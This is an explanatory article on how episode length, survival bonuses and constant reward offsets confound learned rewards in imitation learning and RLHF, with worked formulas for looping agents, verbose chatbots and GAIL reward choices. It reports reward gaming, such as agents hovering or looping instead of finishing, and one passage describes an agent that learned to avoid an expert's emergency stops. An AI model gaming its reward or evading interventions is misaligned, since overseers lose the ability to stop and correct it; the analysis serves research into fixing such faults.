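# Episode length and survival as hidden confounders in learned reward models

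## Rewards, returns and how episodes end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. In a board game, the designer can write the reward down directly, with one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody has such a formula for a helpful answer, and for many robot tasks writing one is slow and easy to get wrong. Researchers therefore often fit a function, called a reward model, to human data, either demonstrations of the task or people's judgements of attempts at it. They then train the agent on the model's scores as if those scores were the real objective. One recurring fault among many in reward models is that the score rises with how long the behaviour lasts, so training produces behaviour that lasts longer without being better.

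Suppose a simulated robot arm has to bring its gripper to one of three blocks on a table in as few steps as possible. Reaching the block ends the episode (one run of the task, from a starting state until it ends). The training program learns a reward from many demonstrations by a person in a virtual-reality headset. This reward is positive at every step, and larger where the arm's behaviour looks like the person's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used this set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and explained that such a reward encourages loops, or small movements that keep the arm close to the states the demonstrator passed through. The arm can keep collecting reward by hovering beside the block, but reaching the block ends the episode and the reward with it. Robotics researchers still have to guard against this. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement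 of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, warn that when success ends the episode, positive rewards give an agent an incentive to "stay alive" and never complete the task.

To train a chatbot, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its answers, then train the chatbot further to raise its score. As the score rises, the answers get longer. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose", partly because the people who judged the answers preferred longer ones that looked more comprehensive. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the rise in reward came from anything other than longer answers.

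The arm's and the chatbot's rewards both come from human data and increase with duration, over which both systems have some control. But duration increases the two rewards in different ways. The arm receives a reward at every step, and these rewards add up, so ten more steps near the block bring ten more rewards even if none of those steps achieves anything. The chatbot receives one score for the finished answer, and the reward model tends to score longer answers higher. Subtracting a large enough constant from the arm's per-step reward would remove the incentive to hover, but subtracting the same constant from the chatbot's scores would leave the preference for long answers unchanged.

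In both cases duration is a suspected confounder, roughly a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, making their association misleading. *DERAIL* (2020), which introduces a set of diagnostic tasks for reward-learning algorithms, points out, for example, that an algorithm that prolongs episodes because of a programming convention will look competent on any task where staying in the episode happens to be the goal.

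### States, actions and returns

The usual formal description of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, write it as a tuple

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. For the robot arm, a state records where the blocks and the gripper are, an action is a small displacement of the gripper, and the physics simulator supplies $p$. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

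At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and moves to $S_{t+1}$. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

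$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. With $\gamma = 1$ that sum is infinite, so tasks without an end need $\gamma < 1$. Tasks that are sure to end do not need discounting.

Training maximises the return rather than the reward of any single step, so a reward function can rank individual steps sensibly and still rank whole episodes badly. The return adds up the rewards from every step, so it depends on how many steps an episode has as well as how good they are.

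### How an episode ends

In most control tasks, the environment ends an episode when the agent reaches a goal, fails, or uses up a fixed budget of steps. Some tasks have a fixed horizon, so every episode lasts equally long, while others have a variable horizon, so the agent's behaviour can change the length. *AnyBody* (2025), a suite of test tasks for robot manipulation, contains one of each. Its reach task runs for a fixed time, so the agent cannot get extra steps. The designers chose this because the arm is usually still moving when it arrives at the target, and they wanted it to learn to stay there. The push task ends as soon as the object crosses the boundary on the goal side, so the agent can get extra steps by not pushing the object across.

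The formula for the return has an infinite sum in it, and an episode that ends has finitely many rewards. Machado, in lecture slides for a university course, presents the standard fix, which lets one notation serve both for tasks that end and for tasks that continue for ever. When an episode ends, the agent enters an imaginary absorbing state, which it never leaves and in which it earns nothing:

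$$p(s_{\text{abs}} \mid s_{\text{abs}}, a) = 1, \qquad r(s_{\text{abs}}, a) = 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a.$$

If the episode ends at step $T$, the return becomes

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \;+\; \sum_{k=T-t}^{\infty} \gamma^k \cdot 0,$$

and the second sum is there only for the sake of the notation. An episode that stops because time has run out needs separate treatment, since the recording stops but the agent may well be in a state from which it could have earned more. Kostrikov and colleagues accordingly attach the absorbing state only to runs that reach a genuine terminal state.

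The zero reward after an episode ends causes no problem as long as the designer sets the other rewards with it in mind. To make an agent finish quickly, a designer can give it a negative reward at each step. Scherer and colleagues do this on some tasks for the agents they use for comparison, giving them −1 per step so that the zero after success is an improvement. In a task such as Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to avoid falling over, designers instead give a small positive reward for each step upright, called a survival bonus. Both choices work because the designer knows how the value of stopping compares with that of continuing. Learned rewards may not be set relative to zero in this way, and in a variable-horizon task, shifting them all up or down by the same amount can change which behaviour is best.

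Mathematically, the value after an episode ends does not have to be zero. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models the end of an episode as an endless run of absorbing states with their own learned reward. A program that stops adding rewards when the episode stops implicitly sets the value after the end to zero.

### Three ways to learn a reward from people

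Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour earns a high return. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a high return under a given reward, then trains an agent on the learned reward. Behavioural cloning is a simpler alternative that skips the reward and trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each state. However, small errors carry the agent into states where it has no demonstration to copy.

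The inverse problem does not have a unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Methods need a further principle to choose among the candidate rewards, and a common one is to assume a noisy expert who takes better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The hovering arm comes from adversarial imitation learning, another method in this family. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues note that such a reward may not correspond to any true reward for the task. It is used to bring the agent's pattern of states and actions close to the expert's.

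Direct rating needs no demonstrations. A person watches the agent and scores what it does, step by step or once at the end, say from −1 for bad to +1 for good. A regression then fits a function $\hat r$ to the ratings $h_i$, for instance by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(\hat r(s_i, a_i) - h_i\big)^2.$$

A rating scale has a zero, but the rater decides what it means in practice. If a rater mildly praises every passable move, the reward is positive almost everywhere, regardless of how much finishing the task should be worth.

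Pairwise comparison avoids asking anyone for a number. The person sees two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt $x$ and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each output has a score $R$, and the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,A)}}{e^{R(x,A)} + e^{R(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,A) - R(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

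Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{R(x,A)}$ gives the second form, in which $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, the probability of preferring A is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A scores 1 higher and about 95 per cent if A scores 3 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices people made, which means maximising the sum of $\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$ over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred output and $y^-$ is the other.

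This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends subtracting the average score from raw reward-model outputs, which also makes later training more stable. The formula also doesn't account for why people chose an answer. If they pick the longer of two answers somewhat more often, whether because it contains more or because it looks more thorough, the best-fitting scores will tend to be higher for longer answers.

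### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model of this kind to train a language model. Developers start with a language model already trained to imitate good answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI sampled several replies at the same point in a conversation and had trainers rank them by quality, so each ranking yielded a set of pairwise comparisons. Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes one whole response to a prompt, the reward model scores that response once, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

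Left to itself this loop can wander into strange text that happens to score well. Developers fitted the reward model to text of a certain kind, and its scores mean little far away from that text. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. In the version that Singhal and colleagues use, training maximises the average of

$$R(x, y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\big).$$

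The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the current model $\pi$ writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model produces text that the starting model would rarely have produced. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence adds up token by token. For the same drift per token, a longer response therefore receives a larger penalty. This mildly discourages length, although that is not the penalty's purpose.

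The whole arrangement fits the MDP, as Yang and colleagues set out. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition just appends that token. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, when the single score $R_T$ arrives. With only one reward at the end, the return is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T.$$

Nearly all such training sets $\gamma = 1$, so the return equals the score, however long the response. With a smaller discount factor, the return also depends on length. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the return at the first token is about 91 per cent of the score for a 100-token response and about 37 per cent for a 1,000-token response. Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a simple way to favour short answers, but this works only when scores are positive. Discounting shrinks negative scores towards zero, which favours longer answers,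 and scores fitted to comparisons can easily be negative.

A response ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length, so the model determines the length of its own episodes up to that limit. Yang and colleagues call this a design challenge absent from classic reinforcement learning. That seems too strong, because the robot arm also affects how long its episode lasts, and some control tasks have an explicit stopping action. For example, the agents in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) could end an episode with a "Done" action, which the researchers had also added to the end of every expert demonstration.

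The arm can prolong its episode only by staying away from the block, which leaves its task unfinished, but a chatbot can prolong its episode after completing its task. It can answer the question in its first sentence and then write six more paragraphs.

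## What a constant added to every reward changes

A reward offset is a constant $c$ added to the reward of every step an agent takes before its episode ends. If the episode lasts $L$ steps, the offset adds $cL$ to the undiscounted return. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, it adds

$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{L-1} c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes an episode's return by an amount that depends only on the number of steps, $L$. With a fixed horizon, $L$ is the same for every episode, so all returns shift equally and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same is true for a task that never ends, where every return shifts by $c/(1-\gamma)$ for discount factor $\gamma$. With a variable horizon, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes, and a large enough constant can reverse the ranking.

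If the agent also receives $c$ at every step in the absorbing state, an episode of $L$ steps gains a further $\gamma^L c/(1-\gamma)$. The total gain is then $c/(1-\gamma)$ for every $L$, so the ranking is again unchanged. In a variable-horizon task, a per-step reward therefore matters only relative to the reward the agent gets after the episode ends. For example, a reward of 1 per step and 0 afterwards produces the same behaviour as a reward of 0 per step and −1 per step forever afterwards.

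A program can therefore contain a survival bonus that nobody put there. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which an expert could halt the agent with an emergency stop, ending the episode. Being stopped carried no reward or penalty of its own. But because a stop cut off all the other reward the agent could have collected, the agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The paper's remedy treats a stop as a break in the recording, so that the estimated value of the next state still counts.

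Other designers want the bonus. Hopper has one, and so does *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training walking robots. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated body with muscles earns $1-f$ per step, where $f$ varies with its behaviour. When the researchers trained the body on survival alone, it survived no better than under the ordinary reward and used more muscle effort. They concluded that the constant 1 already gave it a substantial incentive to survive.

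Adding a constant to every reward can make the best policy harder to find, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports this problem with PPO, a widely used training algorithm that learns a policy together with an estimate of future returns. A constant shift made the returns large, so the estimate was badly wrong at first. A standard implementation caps the combined size of the updates to the policy and the estimate. Correcting the estimate took up most of that limit, so the policy barely learned. The researchers had to separate the networks for the policy and the estimate and cap each network's updates individually.

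### When looping beats finishing

Take an agent that can reach a goal in $L$ steps and earn $G$ on the last one, or circle for ever without reaching it. It receives the offset $c$ at every step either way. The two returns are

$$\text{finish: } \gamma^{L-1}G + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{loop: } \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting the offset terms leaves $\gamma^L c/(1-\gamma)$ on the side of looping and $\gamma^{L-1}G$ on the side of finishing. Looping wins when

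$$c > \frac{G(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

For $G = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.0101, so an offset of roughly one per cent of the goal's value is enough to make the agent avoid the goal.

$L$ has dropped out. The agent collects $c$ all the way to the goal whatever it intends to do there, so the decision comes down to the last step, where it can take $G$ and stop or give up $G$ and collect $c$ from the next step onwards. Distance changes the size of the gap but never its sign:

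| Steps to the goal | Offset | Return from finishing | Return from looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

The threshold shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, from about 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Without discounting, any positive offset makes an endless loop infinitely valuable. If the program instead ends every episode after $H$ steps and does not discount, looping earns more than reaching the goal when $c(H-L) > G$, so the threshold then depends on the distance to the goal.

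Adding a negative constant to every reward can make it optimal to end an episode early, even with a bad outcome. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a grid on which a delivery van receives −1 per move, +50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Both events end the episode. Suppose a sheep is one move away and the destination is ten moves further. If the constant lowers the reward per move below −10, the ten extra moves subtract more than the 100 points that separate the two endings, and the best policy is to drive into the sheep.

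### What comparisons reveal about the offset

If a constant this small can turn a task upside down, it matters whether the data determine it. Reward learning in control tasks usually relies on comparisons of segments, short stretches of behaviour cut from episodes. The standard assumption is that people choose by partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is

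$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in 1} r_t - \sum_{t \in 2} r_t\Big).$$

Adding $c$ to every reward changes the difference inside the brackets by $c(L_1 - L_2)$. This change is zero for segments of equal length, so here too the offset cannot be identified from any number of comparisons. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Changing that reward to +1 leaves every predicted preference the same, but the best policy now avoids the goal. They add that this problem "has arisen dramatically" in their own experiments.

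Some researchers have avoided this problem by normalising the learned reward, squashing it into a fixed range or penalising large weights. Each of these methods sets a zero point for the reward. Knox and colleagues point out that the papers using them do not discuss what that choice assumes about the task. Other researchers make every episode the same length, which removes the problem during training but also hides it in evaluation.

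Comparing segments of different lengths does give information about $c$, but it may be the wrong information. The fitted offset will pick up any association between length and preference that the rest of the reward function does not explain. Suppose segments that are ten steps longer win 62 per cent of the time and nothing else predicts the choice. The best fit satisfies $\sigma(10c) = 0.62$, so

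$$c = \tfrac{1}{10}\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.049.$$

This is almost five times the threshold for a goal worth 1. To keep the agent from looping at $\gamma = 0.99$, the goal's fitted reward would have to exceed about 4.85. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that means people would have to prefer a segment that reaches the goal to an otherwise equal one more than 99 per cent of the time. A mild preference for longer clips is therefore enough to outweigh a strong preference for success. The preference for longer clips may have nothing to do with the value of continuing. If people prefer them only because they show more of the task getting done, length is a confounder, and the agent will be rewarded for it at every step.

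In principle, richer comparisons can identify the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people choose by partial return with Bradley-Terry noise, unlimited comparisons between fragments of any length, including empty ones, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step measures that step's reward against zero. However, it is hard to imagine asking a person whether one second of robot footage is better than none. The result also requires the assumed choice rule to be true, and the 62 per cent example shows what can happen if it isn't.

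### Judging a segment by regret

Knox and colleagues doubt that people choose between segments by partial return. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. The standard model therefore predicts that people would pick each equally often, but nearly anyone would pick the steps towards the goal.

Their alternative uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return obtainable from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return after taking action $a$ there. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the total shortfall over its steps:

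$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

People are then more likely to prefer the segment with less regret. If transitions are deterministic, the sum simplifies to $V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\big)$, so regret accounts for where a segment starts and ends. Two steps towards the goal have regret 0, while two steps away from it have regret 4, because the agent wastes two moves and needs two more to undo them.

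A constant offset changes regret because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on everything that could happen later, including the end of the episode. The move onto the goal has no regret at −1 per step, but at +1 per step it gives up all future reward, so its regret is large. If a person keeps choosing segments that reach the goal, the second reward function is improbable, even if all the segments have equal length. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited preferences generated by regret, any reward function that fits those preferences best has the same optimal policies as the true one. Their proof uses the fact that a segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked segments identify the optimal actions in each state.

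Fifty online workers learned the rules of the delivery task on a 10 × 10 grid, then gave 1,812 preferences between three-step segments. The regret model predicted their choices modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The resulting behaviour at first differed much more. Reward functions fitted to the first 1,437 preferences scored 0.999 with the regret model and −12.7 with partial return, on a scale where 0 is a van driving at random and 1 is the best possible van.

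In these early data, both segments of a pair always had the same number of steps before termination, so the data could not determine the offset under partial return. The researchers then added segments in which the van finishes after one or two moves and spends the remaining steps in the absorbing state, whose reward they set to zero. With these included, both models produced near-optimal policies for the van from the full dataset. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings, the score for partial return fell back to −12.7. This is strong evidence that the offset caused the failure, although it comes from one small grid.

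Knox and colleagues call the repair imperfect. It assumes that people assign zero value to the time after an episode, but a person may well think that a van that has finished its delivery is free to do something else useful. The designer supplies this zero, which the comparisons do not contain.

Regret also requires the people judging to know what good behaviour looks like. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone who wrongly believes that a grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left is a short cut to a treasure on the right. That person prefers the robot to go left. A learner that assumes regret, and knows the grid does not wrap, will infer that something on the left is rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy propose using the bootstrapped return instead, which is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. The learner fits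 this estimate alongside the reward, so the mistaken belief affects the estimate and not the reward. But their theorem concerns behaviour that never ends, and the reward it recovers can differ from the person's own by a constant. That constant is harmless in their setting but would matter in a program that stops counting reward at the end of an episode.

*SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret, and assumes only that the person understands where the agent's current policy leads. Another option is to influence how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that training people to follow a chosen model brought their answers close to it. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. For one of the models, the effect of training disappeared when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly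 because of fatigue.

### A learned advantage used as a reward

Most programs nevertheless model people's choices by partial return. If people actually choose by regret, such a program learns the optimal advantage $A^*$ instead of a reward, because $A^*$ is the function $g$ whose sums over segments explain the choices. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when a program then trains an agent on $A^*$ as if it were a reward.

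Using a perfect $A^*$ as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, for any discount factor. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the best possible return from any state is 0, and an agent gets it by taking the best action each time. Learning is also faster, because the agent can see immediately from each step's reward whether it has made a mistake.

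A fitted advantage has errors, though, and its overall level is arbitrary because a constant cancels in equal-length comparisons. The best action in a state might get +0.03 or −0.03 instead of 0. These errors add up around a loop, a path that returns to the state it started from. If any loop has a positive total, an undiscounted agent can repeat it to collect unlimited reward, so it will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever would lower the agent's total reward without limit, so it will end the episode however it can. Whether the agent seeks or avoids termination depends on the sign of the best loop's total, which may be an accident of the fit.

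Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids. The best policy was to finish in some grids and to keep going forever in others. For each fitted function, they compared an agent trained with it as the reward to an agent that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant doesn't affect the second agent, because it shifts the scores of all actions in a state equally. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. So using the fitted function as a reward is often harmless, and when it does harm, the cause is nearly always a bias for or against termination.

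Adding segments that continue into the absorbing state, with the reward there set to zero, reduces the bias. Across 30 larger random grids, these segments moved the learned function's highest value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, and the effect grew with more data. Agents that used the function as a reward performed poorly without these segments, but with them did about as well as agents that took the action the function scored highest.

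Another option is to subtract the highest value in each state, so that the best action scores exactly 0. On the 90 small grids, this removed all difference between the two kinds of agent. Knox and colleagues advise against it because, if people actually choose by partial return, the subtraction can change which policy is optimal. They could not explain what determines the sign of the best loop, and they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from termination is frequent even with the absorbing-state segments.

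### Shifts that depend only on the prompt

The usual way of training chatbots avoids this problem. Each comparison pairs two responses $y$ to the same prompt $x$, so the data cannot determine any amount $b(x)$ added to every score for that prompt.

Responses to one prompt might score around 8 and responses to another around −3 for no reason. This offset, $b(x)$, doesn't change which response is best for a prompt. The language model doesn't choose its prompts, and the episode ends after one scored response, so $b(x)$ shifts the score of every available response equally. The same holds with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$, and the factor $e^{b(x)/\lambda}$ is common to all responses, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

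The shifts that the comparisons cannot reveal here do not matter, unlike the one in the delivery task, which determined the outcome. A preference for longer answers does not cancel as these shifts do, because two answers to the same prompt can differ in length.

Knox and colleagues point out that chatbots hold conversations of many turns, but their training treats each turn as a separate problem, in effect setting the discount factor between turns to zero. The regret model offers a justification, since a learned advantage already includes the later consequences of a response and can be maximised turn by turn. If developers instead added up the scores over a whole conversation, $b(x)$ would stop being harmless, because each response affects which prompts come next and whether the user sends another message. A reward model that tended to score everything above zero would then add a survival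 bonus at every turn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between preference models largely disappear for single responses. The differences return when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for regret in models that reason in steps, on the grounds that people judge a partial solution by where they expect it to lead.

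### Potential-based shaping and the end of the episode

Adding a constant is the simplest change one can make to a reward function. Designers often make more elaborate changes, such as adding small rewards for progress so that an agent does not have to find a distant goal by luck. These rewards can also produce loops. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles.

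In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, lets the designer assign a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state and pay the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $n$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. They cancel, and only the two ends are left:

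$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The last term is the same whatever the agent does from a given start. In a task that never ends, the middle term, $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$, goes to zero, so the best policy does not change. If episodes do end, this term remains as a reward that depends on where and when the agent stops. Suppose the goal has reward 1 and potential 0, and a dead end has reward 0 and potential 5. If both are a few steps away and both end the episode, the agent will choose the dead end.

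The remedy Forbes and colleagues describe is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. This restores the guarantee even if episodes vary in length. A constant potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ adds $c$ to the reward at every step before the last, as a plain offset does. With the potential set to zero at the end, the final step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is the value of receiving $c$ forever. A plain offset lacks this final term, so an agent that ends the episode forgoes whatever $c$ would have added later.

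Some designers accept the distortion to speed up learning. If only the goal carries a reward and the final potential is zero, all episodes from the same start that miss the goal have the same shaped return, so an agent can't tell from its return whether it came close. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, therefore do not set the final potential to zero, and they train two learners on the same experience. The learner trained on the shaped reward decides where to explore, and they keep the policy learned from the original reward.

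## Absorbing-state bias in imitation learning

A designer who shapes a reward by hand knows the potential function and can set it to zero when an episode ends. Adversarial imitation learning computes each step's reward from a classifier's output, so no one sets the reward's level directly. The formula that converts this output into a reward can by itself give the agent an incentive to prolong the episode or to end it.

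### From classifier to reward

Most of this work builds on GAIL, the method that Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL starts with recordings of an expert, a policy with random weights and a discriminator with random weights. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs $D(s,a)$, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own $D$ is the probability that it came from the agent, so their formulas look reversed.) Training then repeats a short loop:

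1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. A gradient step changes the discriminator so as to raise $\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D)]$. This pushes $D$ towards 1 on the expert's pairs and towards 0 on the agent's.
3. A reinforcement learning step changes the policy so as to raise its return, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward for each step.

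For a given policy $\pi$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}, \qquad \rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(S_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and $\rho_E$ is the expert's. Different policies have different occupancy measures, so an agent that matches $\rho_E$ has copied the expert's policy. The discriminator can then do no better than output 1/2 everywhere.

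Ho and Ermon derived their method for tasks that never end. It allows only rewards above zero, which is harmless in such tasks because adding a constant shifts every return equally. But programmers then used the same reward in tasks that do end, and stopped adding reward once an episode ended. In their large study *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out that the link between maximising such a reward and matching the expert assumes that all episodes have the same length.

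### What each formula rewards before training

Researchers mostly choose among three formulas. The positive reward $-\log(1-D)$ is the original one, and the negative reward $\log D$ is an obvious alternative. Their sum, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, comes from a 2017 method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and can take either sign, so it has the name neutral reward. With natural logarithms, the values are:

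| $D$ | Positive reward | Negative reward | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three increase with $D$, so they rank steps in the same order, by how much each step looks like the expert's, but they differ in whether taking a step is better than having stopped.

Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 for everything. The positive reward is then a survival bonus of 0.69 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this bonus was enough to bring an agent in Hopper to about a third of the expert's score. The negative reward is a penalty of 0.69 per step, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. The neutral reward is zero, so it favours neither longer nor shorter episodes. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning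 with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to prolong episodes survival bias and the tendency to end them early termination bias.

Training changes the size of the positive and negative rewards but not their sign, so the positive reward can't penalize an agent for wasting time, and the negative reward can't give it a bonus for staying upright.

### A loop that earns more than the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with the positive reward in a task with three states ($s_1$, $s_2$ and a goal). The only action in $s_1$ leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$ the agent can go on to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to $s_1$. The expert takes the direct path, $s_1 \to s_2 \to \text{goal}$. A looping agent returns to $s_1$ once before reaching the goal, taking the path $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_1 \to s_2 \to \text{goal}$.

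Let $r_1$ be the reward for the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$, $r_b$ for the step back, and $r_g$ for the step to the goal. The two returns are

$$R_E = r_1 + \gamma r_g, \qquad R_{\text{loop}} = r_1 + \gamma r_b + \gamma^2 r_1 + \gamma^3 r_g.$$

The expert never steps back, so a well-trained discriminator outputs 0 for that step and $r_b = -\log 1 = 0$. This is the lowest value the positive reward can take. Setting $R_{\text{loop}} < R_E$ and cancelling gives the condition for the expert's path to earn more:

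$$r_1 < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_g.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction is about 0.02, so the reward for reaching the goal would have to be about fifty times the reward for the ordinary step before it.

The discriminator's outputs follow from counting. Half of the expert's steps go from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and half go to the goal. Of the looping agent's four steps, two go from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and one goes to the goal. The best discriminator therefore outputs

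$$D_1 = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2} = \frac12, \qquad D_g = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac23.$$

The rewards are $r_1 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$ and $r_g = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$. (Kostrikov and colleagues give 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms with the same ratio.) The goal step earns only about 1.6 times as much as the ordinary step, so the condition fails badly. The expert's path returns 1.78 and the looping path 2.44. The expert's path would return more only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.73, far lower than it is normally set.

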